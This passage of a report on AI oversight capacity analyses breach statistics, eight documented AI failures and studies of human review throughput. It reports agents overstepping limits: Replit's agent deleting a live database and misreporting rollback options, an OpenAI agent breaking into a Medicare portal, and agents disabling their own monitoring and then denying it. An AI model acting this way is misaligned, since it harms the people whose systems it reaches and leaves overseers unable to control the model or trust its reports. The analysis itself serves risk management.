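Most of the other organizations also had no access controls, so the 92% does not show that such controls would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. If 40% of the whole sample used them, about 60% did not, and the 92% should be compared with that 60%.

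In a group of 1,000 breached organizations with the same proportions, about 200 would have had an AI-related breach, and 184 of those (92%) would have lacked access controls. Since 600 would have lacked controls in total, the remaining 416 would be among the 800 organizations whose breach did not involve an attack on AI, or 52% of them. The fair comparison is therefore between 92% and 52%, which is still a large difference.

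By the same counts, 184 of the 600 organizations without access controls (31%) had an AI-related breach, compared with 16 of the 400 with controls (4%). Organizations without controls were nearly eight times as likely to have had one.

That ratio holds only if IBM's two figures use the same definition, and they may not. The 92% covers organizations that lacked "proper" AI access controls, while the 40% covers organizations that used access controls on AI models and data. An organization with a weak password on its AI system could be in both groups. If some organizations were in both, more than 60% of the sample lacked proper controls, and the ratio shrinks quickly.

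| Share of all organizations lacking proper controls | AI-related breach without proper controls | AI-related breach with proper controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 4% | 7.7 |
| 75% | 25% | 6% | 3.8 |
| 85% | 22% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 92% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

In the last row the association disappears, although the headline figure is still 92%. The first row is also fragile because its 4% represents only about ten organizations in the real sample of 602.

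Hindsight could inflate the 92% as well. A company whose AI system was attacked will look hard at its access controls and may decide they weren't proper because they failed, while a company breached through a stolen laptop has no reason to look. A company may also have tightened its controls after the attack, in which case the overall 40% would include controls that didn't exist when the attacker got in.

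An opposite bias could make the controls look less useful than they are. Some of the 602 organizations may use hardly any AI, so they have no AI access controls and little AI for an attacker to target. Including them would lower the breach rate among organizations without controls.

Even with perfect definitions, weak access controls might not be the cause of the breaches. IBM traces many AI-related breaches to familiar weaknesses such as vulnerable applications, badly configured cloud services and compromised connections between programs. A company that neglects these probably neglects AI access controls too. Adding access controls for AI without fixing the other weaknesses might therefore prevent far fewer attacks than the ratio suggests.

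The study can't measure how likely a breach is, because every organization in it had already suffered one. Among those without access controls, 31% of breaches involved AI. If one in ten such organizations has a breach each year, about 3% a year have an AI-related one. If one in a hundred does, the figure is 0.3%. An insurer deciding whether to delay its claims agent needs that yearly risk, which would have to come from data that include organizations with no breach.

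In the surveys, executives describe a wide gap between AI use and oversight, and organizations with stronger controls report fewer incidents. The surveys don't estimate how many incidents a given control would prevent. The insurer could estimate this itself by applying a new control, such as an automatic check of each refusal against the policy wording, to a randomly chosen half of its claims. Staff would then decide a sample from each half again, without knowing which half each claim came from. If the check cut wrong decisions from 4% to 1%, about 420 claims from each half would give the insurer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a cut from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 claims from each half, and the insurer's 20 reviewers would need far longer.

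## Documented failures and what oversight would have changed

A controlled test like that would take the insurer weeks and cover only its own claims. Other organizations' failures can be studied without running a new test. Eight cases from 2021 to 2026 are publicly documented well enough to compare what the organization deployed, what went wrong, what it cost, which part of oversight capacity was missing, and whether a delay, a smaller first release or a single control would have prevented the failure.

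### Agents that could reach too much

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, ran a 12-day experiment building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change any code, and then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

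The harm was small. Lemkin lost time, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. The system lacked limits on access, so an agent that was still building the software could delete real records. Lemkin had told the agent in a chat to leave the code alone, but nothing in the system enforced that order. Replit later began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode.

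A customer who waited until September to try Replit would have had those protections, but largely because Lemkin had lost his database in July. A smaller trial would not have helped, since his was already a one-person experiment lasting 12 days. The insurer could make the same mistake by limiting its claims agent to 50 claims a day while letting it alter every customer's record.

Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025 with Kiro, its AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

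Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the interruption brief but gave no duration. It said the interruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS, and it did not accept the word "outage", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

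The length of the interruption remains uncertain because the newspaper relied on anonymous sources and Amazon was defending a product it sells. The cause is clearer. Amazon blamed the access settings to clear the AI, but an oversight team would want to know about those settings. Amazon is right that any developer tool could have run into the same misconfigured role, but in their October 2026 guidance the US agencies tell operators to expect agents to find such mistakes often. An agent that decides to delete an environment also doesn't pause the way a nervous engineer might.

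Amazon then required a second engineer to review access to live systems. Postponing Kiro would have corrected the role only if someone had used the delay to check roles. The damage stayed small because AWS runs its regions separately, which kept the fault in one of them.

### An agent that broke into a government website

The most serious of the agent cases involved an agent that OpenAI was running only internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Early on June 19, 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages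 that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

Much of the harm came from how long people took to learn of it:

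| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by the end of this period, after a retrospective review |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| September 10 to 11 | 1.5 | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for tips from the public |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | The news took this long to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator |

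The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of that delay. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It also criticized the government's arrangements, which agencies had tested against malicious attackers but had not designed for a novel incident like this one.

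Three parts of oversight failed at OpenAI. The agent had too much access, monitoring did not raise an alert at the time, and nobody had a quick routine for telling the victim. The review that eventually found the breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which suggests how hard it was to find one bad run afterwards.

Delaying the product's release would have made no difference, because OpenAI's agent was still in internal training and evaluation, the stage when a cautious company is supposed to find out whether a system is safe. A test that connects to the outside world can do real damage. For example, an insurer could cause such damage by testing its claims agent on the live payment system.

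Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty test environments caused recent failures during testing at leading AI companies, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. He is probably right that restricting outgoing connections would have stopped this breach, but the agent also needed some source of information to research medical spending. OpenAI could have given it saved copies of public websites, though this would have made the test less realistic.

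In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its handling of the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 and described new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The public account has too little detail to answer every question the other cases do, but it supports Nadella's view that controls must be outside the model's reach. The agent's denial, like the Replit agent's false report about the rollback, is a reason never to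 accept an agent's own account as evidence of what it did.

### Errors that people passed on

Some failures happened even though people handled the AI's output before it was used. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that it contained references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and describes the errors as allegedly AI-generated.

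Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted journalists. Emails released by the department (DEWR) include a journalist's inquiry and a deputy secretary's message to Deloitte demanding an answer by the end of that day. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Deloitte confirmed some footnotes and references were incorrect but stood by the substance of its review. A corrected version appeared on the website in October, this time disclosing the use of a generative AI tool.

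Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract. The larger harm is harder to measure. Officials may have used the report to decide how to treat people on benefits, who had no way to know that some of its sources did not exist.

Staff at Deloitte and at the department had the report before the public did, so human review was in place, at least in form. Apparently nobody looked up the references. If one in ten was invented, a reviewer who checked 29 at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one invented reference. At five minutes each, the check would have taken about two and a half hours.

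A delay would have helped only if someone had used it to check the citations, and a consultant can't release a report to the public in stages. The department's register also had no entry for Deloitte's use of AI, because the original report did not disclose it. Readers who know that a text may contain AI-generated citations will check them differently from readers who assume a consultant typed them in.

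Amazon described another failure of this type in March 2026, after the Financial Times linked AI-written code to outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

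Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, was unimpressed by the company's habit of publishing corrections, which he dates to February 20 and March 11. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) wrote that Amazon's communications had gone from "informing" to "coping". But Amazon could have left out the engineer and the wiki if it were trying only to look good, so that detail is fairly credible.

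The engineer was the human reviewer but probably had no quick way to see that the advice came from an outdated page, and an AI tool's summary tends to hide clues such as an old date at the top. Withholding the tool would have prevented this incident, though the engineer might have read the same page directly. Limiting how much of the shop one change can affect is a more reliable fix, because it also contains mistakes unrelated to AI.

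### Errors that grew while nobody measured them

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy page ruled out applying after the trip. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

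Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and the tribunal remarked that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. In terms of oversight, Air Canada was claiming that the system had no owner. The airline had also been warned a year before the ruling, when Moffatt sent a screenshot and an employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading. An organization with a working incident routine would have paid him then and searched the logs for other customers who had received the same answer.

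Nobody outside the airline knows how many customers got a wrong answer from its chatbot. Most people who get a wrong answer about a fare pay and forget it, like the insurer's customers who accept a wrong refusal. Delaying the launch would have changed nothing, because the error was in one of the chatbot's answers and would have been there whenever it launched. Showing customers the text of the policy page instead of a paraphrase would have prevented it.

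Zillow, the American property website, lost far more. From 2018 it bought, renovated and resold houses at prices that depended on its forecasting software. It expanded city by city and then accelerated, buying about 3,800 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and about 9,700 in the third. Many were worth less than Zillow had paid. In November 2021 it closed the home-buying business, wrote down $304 million, warned of another $240 million to $265 million in losses, and announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

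Zillow could monitor its forecasts by comparing each one with the eventual sale price, but a house takes months to sell. At that third quarter's pace of about 105 homes a day, a four-month wait for results meant buying more than 12,000 homes before the first sale price came in. Zillow had time to react but no recent results to act on, unlike Knight Capital, a trading firm that had almost no time to react when a faulty software release in 2012 lost it more than $400 million in under an hour.

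Zillow would have lost much less if it had held home purchases at the previous quarter's level until more sales had come in. If the write-down fell evenly on the homes it bought in the third quarter, buying 3,800 instead of 9,700 would have cut the loss from $304 million to about $120 million. A smaller first release would not have prevented the loss, because Zillow had already started small and grown for three years.

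Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed course with little damage. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

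Klarna published no loss from the episode, and the assistant stayed in use. The company could reverse course easily because a poor chat rarely does lasting harm, and because it had long hired service staff through outside contractors and could add people without rebuilding a department. The insurer would find this harder, since experienced claims handlers take years to train. Klarna tracked cost closely but needed better monitoring of service quality. Regularly comparing customer satisfaction between AI and human chats, especially on harder questions, might have shown the problem earlier.

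### The eight cases compared

| Case | Known cost | Main missing part | Would a delay alone have prevented it? | Would a smaller first release? | Single control most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2021 | Over $500 million in write-downs and expected losses | Monitoring fast enough for the pace | No | No, but a slower last expansion would have cut the loss | Cap on purchases until earlier homes sold |
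| Air Canada, 2022 | C$812, plus customers who never complained | Owner, incident response | No | No | Show the policy's own text |
| Klarna, 2024–25 | None published | Monitoring of quality | Unlikely | Probably, in part | Compare satisfaction with human chats |
| Replit, July 2025 | Lost time and a refund | Limits on access | Only after others had the accident | No | Separate live database |
| Deloitte, 2025 | A$97,000 refund | Human review, register | No | Not applicable | Look up a sample of references |
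| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | One service in one region, for up to 13 hours | Limits on access | No | No | Correct the role's permissions |
| Amazon shopping site, 2026 | One outage of unstated length | Limits on how far a change spreads | No | Possibly | Apply each change to part of the site first |
| OpenAI and Medicare, June 2026 | Non-public data, a government review | Limits on access, monitoring, incident response | No | No | Restrict outgoing connections in tests |

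The column on delay counts heavily against waiting, but an advocate could fairly object that she proposes waiting until all seven parts work, and in most of the cases at least one didn't. The organizations presumably thought theirs did, though. Amazon has run cloud services for two decades and did not know that its role was wrong. An insurer that waits until it has an access policy, a log and a shutdown plan could still make the same mistake. It would also have to test the controls, for example by logging in as the agent and trying to delete something.

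The case for matching the pace of adoption to oversight capacity is stronger, but only if managers choose the right limit. In the Replit, Cost Explorer and Medicare cases, a single action or a short run of actions did the damage, so a cap on volume would not have helped. Zillow's losses grew with the number of houses, and Klarna's poor service grew with the number of chats, so both companies needed a cap on volume. The insurer needs a volume cap on the agent's payments and a permission limit on the agent's access to the claims database.

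Supporters of learning through adoption can point out that most of the losses were modest and that the organizations fixed the faults afterwards. Replit's later customers are better off because of the failure Lemkin experienced. But the Medicare breach weakens the case for learning by doing, because the people whose systems the agent entered had not agreed to take part. Rudge also checked the Deloitte report without pay.

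### Why an investigator nearly always finds a gap

Every row of the table lists a missing part. This is weaker evidence than it seems that missing parts cause failures, because an investigator could find one in almost any organization.

If each of the seven parts is missing in half of all organizations, independently of the others, about 0.8% of organizations (0.5^7) have all seven. An investigator who looked at eight random organizations would then have a 94% chance of finding at least one gap in every one of them, whether or not they had ever had an accident. If each part is missing in only one organization in five, 79% of organizations still have a gap.

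So the table would look much the same if oversight made no difference. The cases can show whether the gap in oversight was part of how the AI system caused the damage. In the Replit case it was, since the agent could delete the live database only because it had permission to write to it. By Amazon's own account, its misconfigured role led almost as directly to the damage. The link is weaker for Klarna, where better measurement would have revealed the problem but someone would still have had to act on it.

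Hindsight also makes the single control in the last column look more obvious than it was. Before July 2025, a Replit customer could have worried about dozens of things, including leaked passwords, runaway bills and badly written code. Separating the databases was one of many possible precautions, each of which takes time. A fair assessment would compare the time and money needed for all the precautions a sensible person would have considered with the losses they would together have prevented. A list of accidents covers only the losses, and only those that occurred.

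Documented failures would be better evidence if we could compare them with similar organizations that had the same gap in oversight but no accident. Hardly anyone collects such cases, though auditors occasionally provide one. An audit by the Australian National Audit Office found that the health department had not fully followed better practice in setting up a system for detecting Medicare fraud. The system's AI model had helped to identify only eight potential cases, worth an estimated $5.2 million, compared with the 3,779 cases of fraud and non-compliance that the department identified in 2024–25. Weak controls may have done no visible harm here because the department relied on the model so little, which is also an argument for starting small.

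### Failures without a denominator

To judge how risky agents are, a manager needs the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of deployments. The eight cases are only some of the failures, and they don't show how many deployments there were. Eight failures would be a rate of 1% if there were 800 comparable deployments, but only 0.01% if there were 80,000, which would make a policy of waiting look much less sensible.

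The count of known failures is incomplete too. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies themselves decide how, when and what to report when an AI system misbehaves. The public learned of most of the eight cases from outsiders who had a reason to speak, such as a customer who sued, an academic who knew his colleagues' publications, and journalists with sources. No such person publicizes a wrong refusal at a home insurer. Back-office failures are therefore probably more common than the record suggests, and spectacular failures at famous companies are overrepresented.

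Successes are even rarer in the record. Newspapers don't report routine work that goes well, such as an agent resetting 400 passwords. Vendors publish success stories, such as Dayos's account of its help desk, but they choose the best ones, so adding them to the failures would not produce a fair sample.

Public incident databases draw mainly on news reports, so they reflect journalists' choices about what to cover. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from the year before. If the number of AI deployments grew by more than 56% that year, which is quite possible, incidents per deployment fell, and AI was getting safer by that measure. The rise could also reflect only greater press interest in AI.

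Individual entries need checking as well. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes the result as "permanent data loss", although Fortune reported that Lemkin got the data back. Whether a mistake can be reversed should be a main factor in how fast an organization adopts AI, so anyone who sorted risks from that entry would put this incident in the wrong tier.

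Reporting duties would improve the numerator. The Australian review recommends that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, and Thallam thinks the US Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime. The European Union already has one, but Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that while an earlier OpenAI incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face was reportable under the EU's AI Act, later incidents may not be.

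Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because it would not show how often agents act without incident. California can calculate collisions per mile for self-driving test cars because companies have to report the miles they drive. The equivalent for agents would be the number of actions they take, sorted by type, which no government collects. A single organization can easily count its own agents' actions. From its logs and rechecked refusals, the insurer could calculate an error rate that would be more useful for its own decision than any list of incidents elsewhere.

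### Who decides that a launch was premature

Commentators call a launch premature after it has gone badly, and their view of the same launch can change more than once. Klarna's assistant was celebrated as a success in early 2024, but in May 2025 it became a standard example of a company replacing people too soon. By November 2025, Klarna was reporting that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, while the company still offered customers a person to talk to. Whether the original launch was premature depends on when it is judged and how much weight is given to the customers who had a bad year in between.

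Zillow's closure of its house-buying business in November 2021 looked humiliating at the time. The housing market turned the following year, and Zillow's main rival, Opendoor, lost about $1.4 billion. Zillow's expansion still looks reckless, but stopping after one bad quarter, before the market fell, now looks rather good. Leaders more concerned with appearances might have carried on.

Good decisions sometimes end in failure. Suppose a launch has a 95% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 5% chance of losing $500,000. Its expected gain is $70,000, so a company should go ahead if it can survive the loss and its customers wouldn't bear any of it. On average, one in twenty such launches will still fail, and a list of documented failures would include that one but not the nineteen that succeeded.

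The insurer can protect its judgment by writing down, before each launch, what it expects to happen and how likely it thinks a serious failure is. If it launches twenty systems and gives each a 5% chance of failing, it should expect about one failure, and two are no cause for alarm. Four or more would happen less than 2% of the time if the estimates were right. If four fail, the board should conclude that the estimates were too optimistic and hold the next launch until it knows why.

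## Whether human review can keep up with AI output

Advice to wait until oversight catches up, or to expand AI only as fast as oversight grows, depends on oversight being able to catch up. An insurer can install a log, a payment limit and an off switch once, and they will work at almost any volume of decisions. Human review, however, takes some of a person's time for every extra decision the agent makes.

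### The throughput condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the problem in one inequality. People can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. As arithmetic it is hard to dispute, but organizations can easily get L and C wrong.

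The insurer's AI agent can settle 2,000 claims a day. If a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing all of them takes 200 hours. The 20 reviewers each have perhaps five focused hours a day, or 100 hours in total, so they can either review half the claims properly or spend three minutes on each one.

Six minutes may also be too low. Naito counts the work that follows a judgment as part of L, and correcting a wrong decision takes longer than approving a right one. If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong and each takes 45 minutes to correct, the 40 corrections add another 30 hours of work a day. L can also grow as agents take on longer tasks, and the evaluator METR finds that the length of their tasks is increasing quickly.

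### Four ways to make the numbers fit

The insurer can halve the volume, double the staff, review a random half of the claims, or focus on the riskiest. The table leaves out correction time and assumes that reviewers catch every wrong decision they check. For the last option, it also assumes that staff spend ten minutes on each of the 500 riskiest claims, which contain 70% of the errors, and six minutes on each of 100 others chosen at random.

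| Way out | Hours needed | Hours available | Wrong decisions missed per day | What the insurer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the volume | 100 | 100 | 0 | Half the agent's speed |
| Double the staff | 200 | 200 | 0 | Twenty more salaries, and the time to train people |
| Review a random half | 100 | 100 | 20 | Protection for customers whose claims nobody checks |
| Review by risk | 93 | 100 | 11 | Protection for customers whose claims look safe but aren't |

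Halving the number of claims the AI handles is the safest option and can start today. But the other 1,000 claims still need a decision, and deciding a claim from scratch takes longer than checking one. The insurer therefore needs more claims handlers, or customers will wait longer.

Hiring more reviewers delays overload for less time than managers might expect. Naito shows that if the review load grows at a rate g each year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones the overload by ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or 2.6 years at 30% growth. The insurer is already over its limit, so 40 reviewers would only match today's load, and any growth would overload them again.

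The growth argument applies best where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. Naito excludes cases such as diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, where the number of patients limits the volume. Home insurance is more like the hospital case, since the number of burst pipes doesn't grow by 30% a year. Hiring more reviewers would therefore work better for an insurer than for a software company whose agents can write code all night.

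If the insurer only wants to find common errors, it can check a sample of 150 claims, which takes 15 hours, instead of half the claims. That is enough oversight for small payments, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim was wrongly refused and isn't in the sample.

Reviewing claims by risk makes the best use of reviewers' hours if the claims are sorted correctly. But a manager who plans with the average review time can still underestimate the work, because risky claims usually take longer. If the riskiest half is 1,000 claims that need nine minutes each, reviewing only that half takes 150 hours, which is still too much for 20 people.

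None of these plans leaves much spare time. When one reviewer is off sick, 50 claims go unchecked, and a team already using all its hours can't catch up the next day. The insurer should probably plan to use about 80 of its 100 hours.

### What happens past the limit

When a review team has more work than it can check, the work rarely stops, and people approve it faster instead. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a state in which decisions go through but nobody has both the authority to approve them and the time and information to understand them. The approval carries the reviewer's name and looks the same in the record whether she read the file or only saw that the automatic checks had passed.

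They argue that this happens suddenly, and that below some minimum time per decision, a reviewer can't understand the decision at all and relies entirely on signals such as a green tick. They offer no data for a sudden change, and the software evidence below looks more like review becoming gradually less thorough.

Managers may not notice the decline in review quality. Suppose the agent decides 1,000 claims a day, 2% of them wrongly, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 16 and miss 4. If the volume doubles and the rushed reviewers catch only 40%, they still catch 16 but now miss 24. Naito notes that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and here the manager sees 16 corrections a day at either volume.

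Research on patent examiners, which Naito cites, suggests that time matters even for experienced people. When examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. These are the same people, now with more experience, so the lost time is a likely cause.

Even with enough time, reviewers also miss errors. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong.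 For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

If the insurer's reviewers were like the most experienced group, they would catch fewer than half of the agent's errors even with the full six minutes. The experiment may overstate how many errors real reviewers would catch, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and people who rarely see an error probably look less carefully. But classifying a mammogram is a subtler judgment than checking whether a policy covers a burst pipe, so claims reviewers could do better.

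Alert fatigue is a related problem, in which people stop responding to warnings because they get too many. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed reminders about patients' care. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one during a visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may differ in other ways.

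Mitchell and colleagues add that people gradually get worse at reviewing an agent as they do it. A claims handler who only approves decisions gets less practice at making them, so she is least prepared for the unusual case in which the agent fails. They recommend having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence them. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating people between tasks, and having staff regularly work without AI.

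These remedies all take reviewers' time, which is already scarce. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to reach her own view and compare it with the agent's, 20 reviewers can handle only 400 claims a day. Deciding 20 claims a day by hand, at half an hour each, takes another ten hours. The insurer could save time by requiring independent decisions only for refusals and large claims. Planted errors take much less time, since 50 of them take five hours and the insurer could use them just once a month.

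### Evidence from software

Software companies ran into this problem early because AI's output has grown fastest in software. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it goes into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and they met the target in the tenth month. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed, and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it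 was due to AI.

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the figures cover the same months, there were 310 pull requests by April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing a greater amount of careful work, but they couldn't triple it to match the growth in pull requests.

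Yet the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The revert rate is weaker evidence that quality held up, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

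Human review has thinned at other organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the GitHub code of 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level for those pull requests and to 36% for those with AI. The rate may have fallen because AI had already caught the simple mistakes or writes more lines to do the same job, so the drop doesn't directly measure missed errors.

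*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches users. Using data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, the study matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

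Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that one can hardly replace the other. In a simplified version with one stage, where both count equally at the start,

output = [½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8, a gain of 180%, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. An insurer whose agent prepares claims ten times faster would similarly gain little if a person still had to approve each one at the old speed.

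Releases are an imperfect measure because a team that ships monthly makes 12 releases a year however much goes into each one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise. The data cover public projects and provide little information about quality or about software that companies build for themselves.

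DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), according to Salva (2025) in *How are developers using AI?*. In the survey, AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more instability, meaning changes that fail or need unplanned repair. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told theCUBE Research that both speed and stability had fallen with AI use in the 2024 survey, so only speed recovered in 2025. He described the gains to TechTarget as real but not huge.

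### Why the software studies point different ways

The software studies measure different things. He and colleagues report the share of changes that go wrong, but if that share stays constant while the number of changes grows, the number of failures grows too. In their data, reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times while pull requests rose by 1.8. People who have to repair the faults or who suffer from them will notice the number of failures.

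*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the software vendor Faros AI, which found in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, completed 21% more tasks and had 9% more bugs. Total bugs rose, but bugs fell by about a tenth per task and by nearly half per pull request. Depending on the measure, the same data could support any position in this debate.

The studies also cover different organizations. He et al. studied a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and they regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an average. Even there, AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. DORA's average includes companies with weak automated tests and slow processes, which Google Cloud (2025) blames for instability.

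Timing may also explain some of the difference, since DORA's survey predates the most capable coding agents. More recently, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyzed more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells testing tools. The analysis found that success rates on main code had recovered from a five-year low, but that most teams still weren't shipping faster. Unfinished work was piling up because starting a change had become much easier than reviewing one.

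The findings are reasonably consistent. A well-equipped company can double its code without an obvious collapse in quality, while an average one gets less stable software. In both, the stages done by people limit the final result.

The insurer should be careful about applying the good news about software to claims. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls software something of an exception, because a computer can check much of the output and mistakes come to light quickly. Developers can also undo a change. But no automated test catches a wrongly refused claim, and the customer may never complain.

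### Building oversight into the system

If people can't check everything, an organization can move some of the checking into its systems. Spotify did this when AI more than doubled its monthly code changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company changed its testing, monitoring and capacity for rolling changes back. Built-in controls were also associated with better results in IBM's survey, though the survey didn't show that the controls caused them.

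The insurer can build in several kinds of check. A hard limit, such as requiring a person's approval for any payment above £2,000, works the same way on the thousandth claim as on the first. An ordinary program can confirm that the policy was in force and that nobody has already claimed for the same damage. Neither check can determine whether a photograph shows a flood or a leak the customer ignored for a year, so the insurer might use a second AI system to review the first one's judgment.

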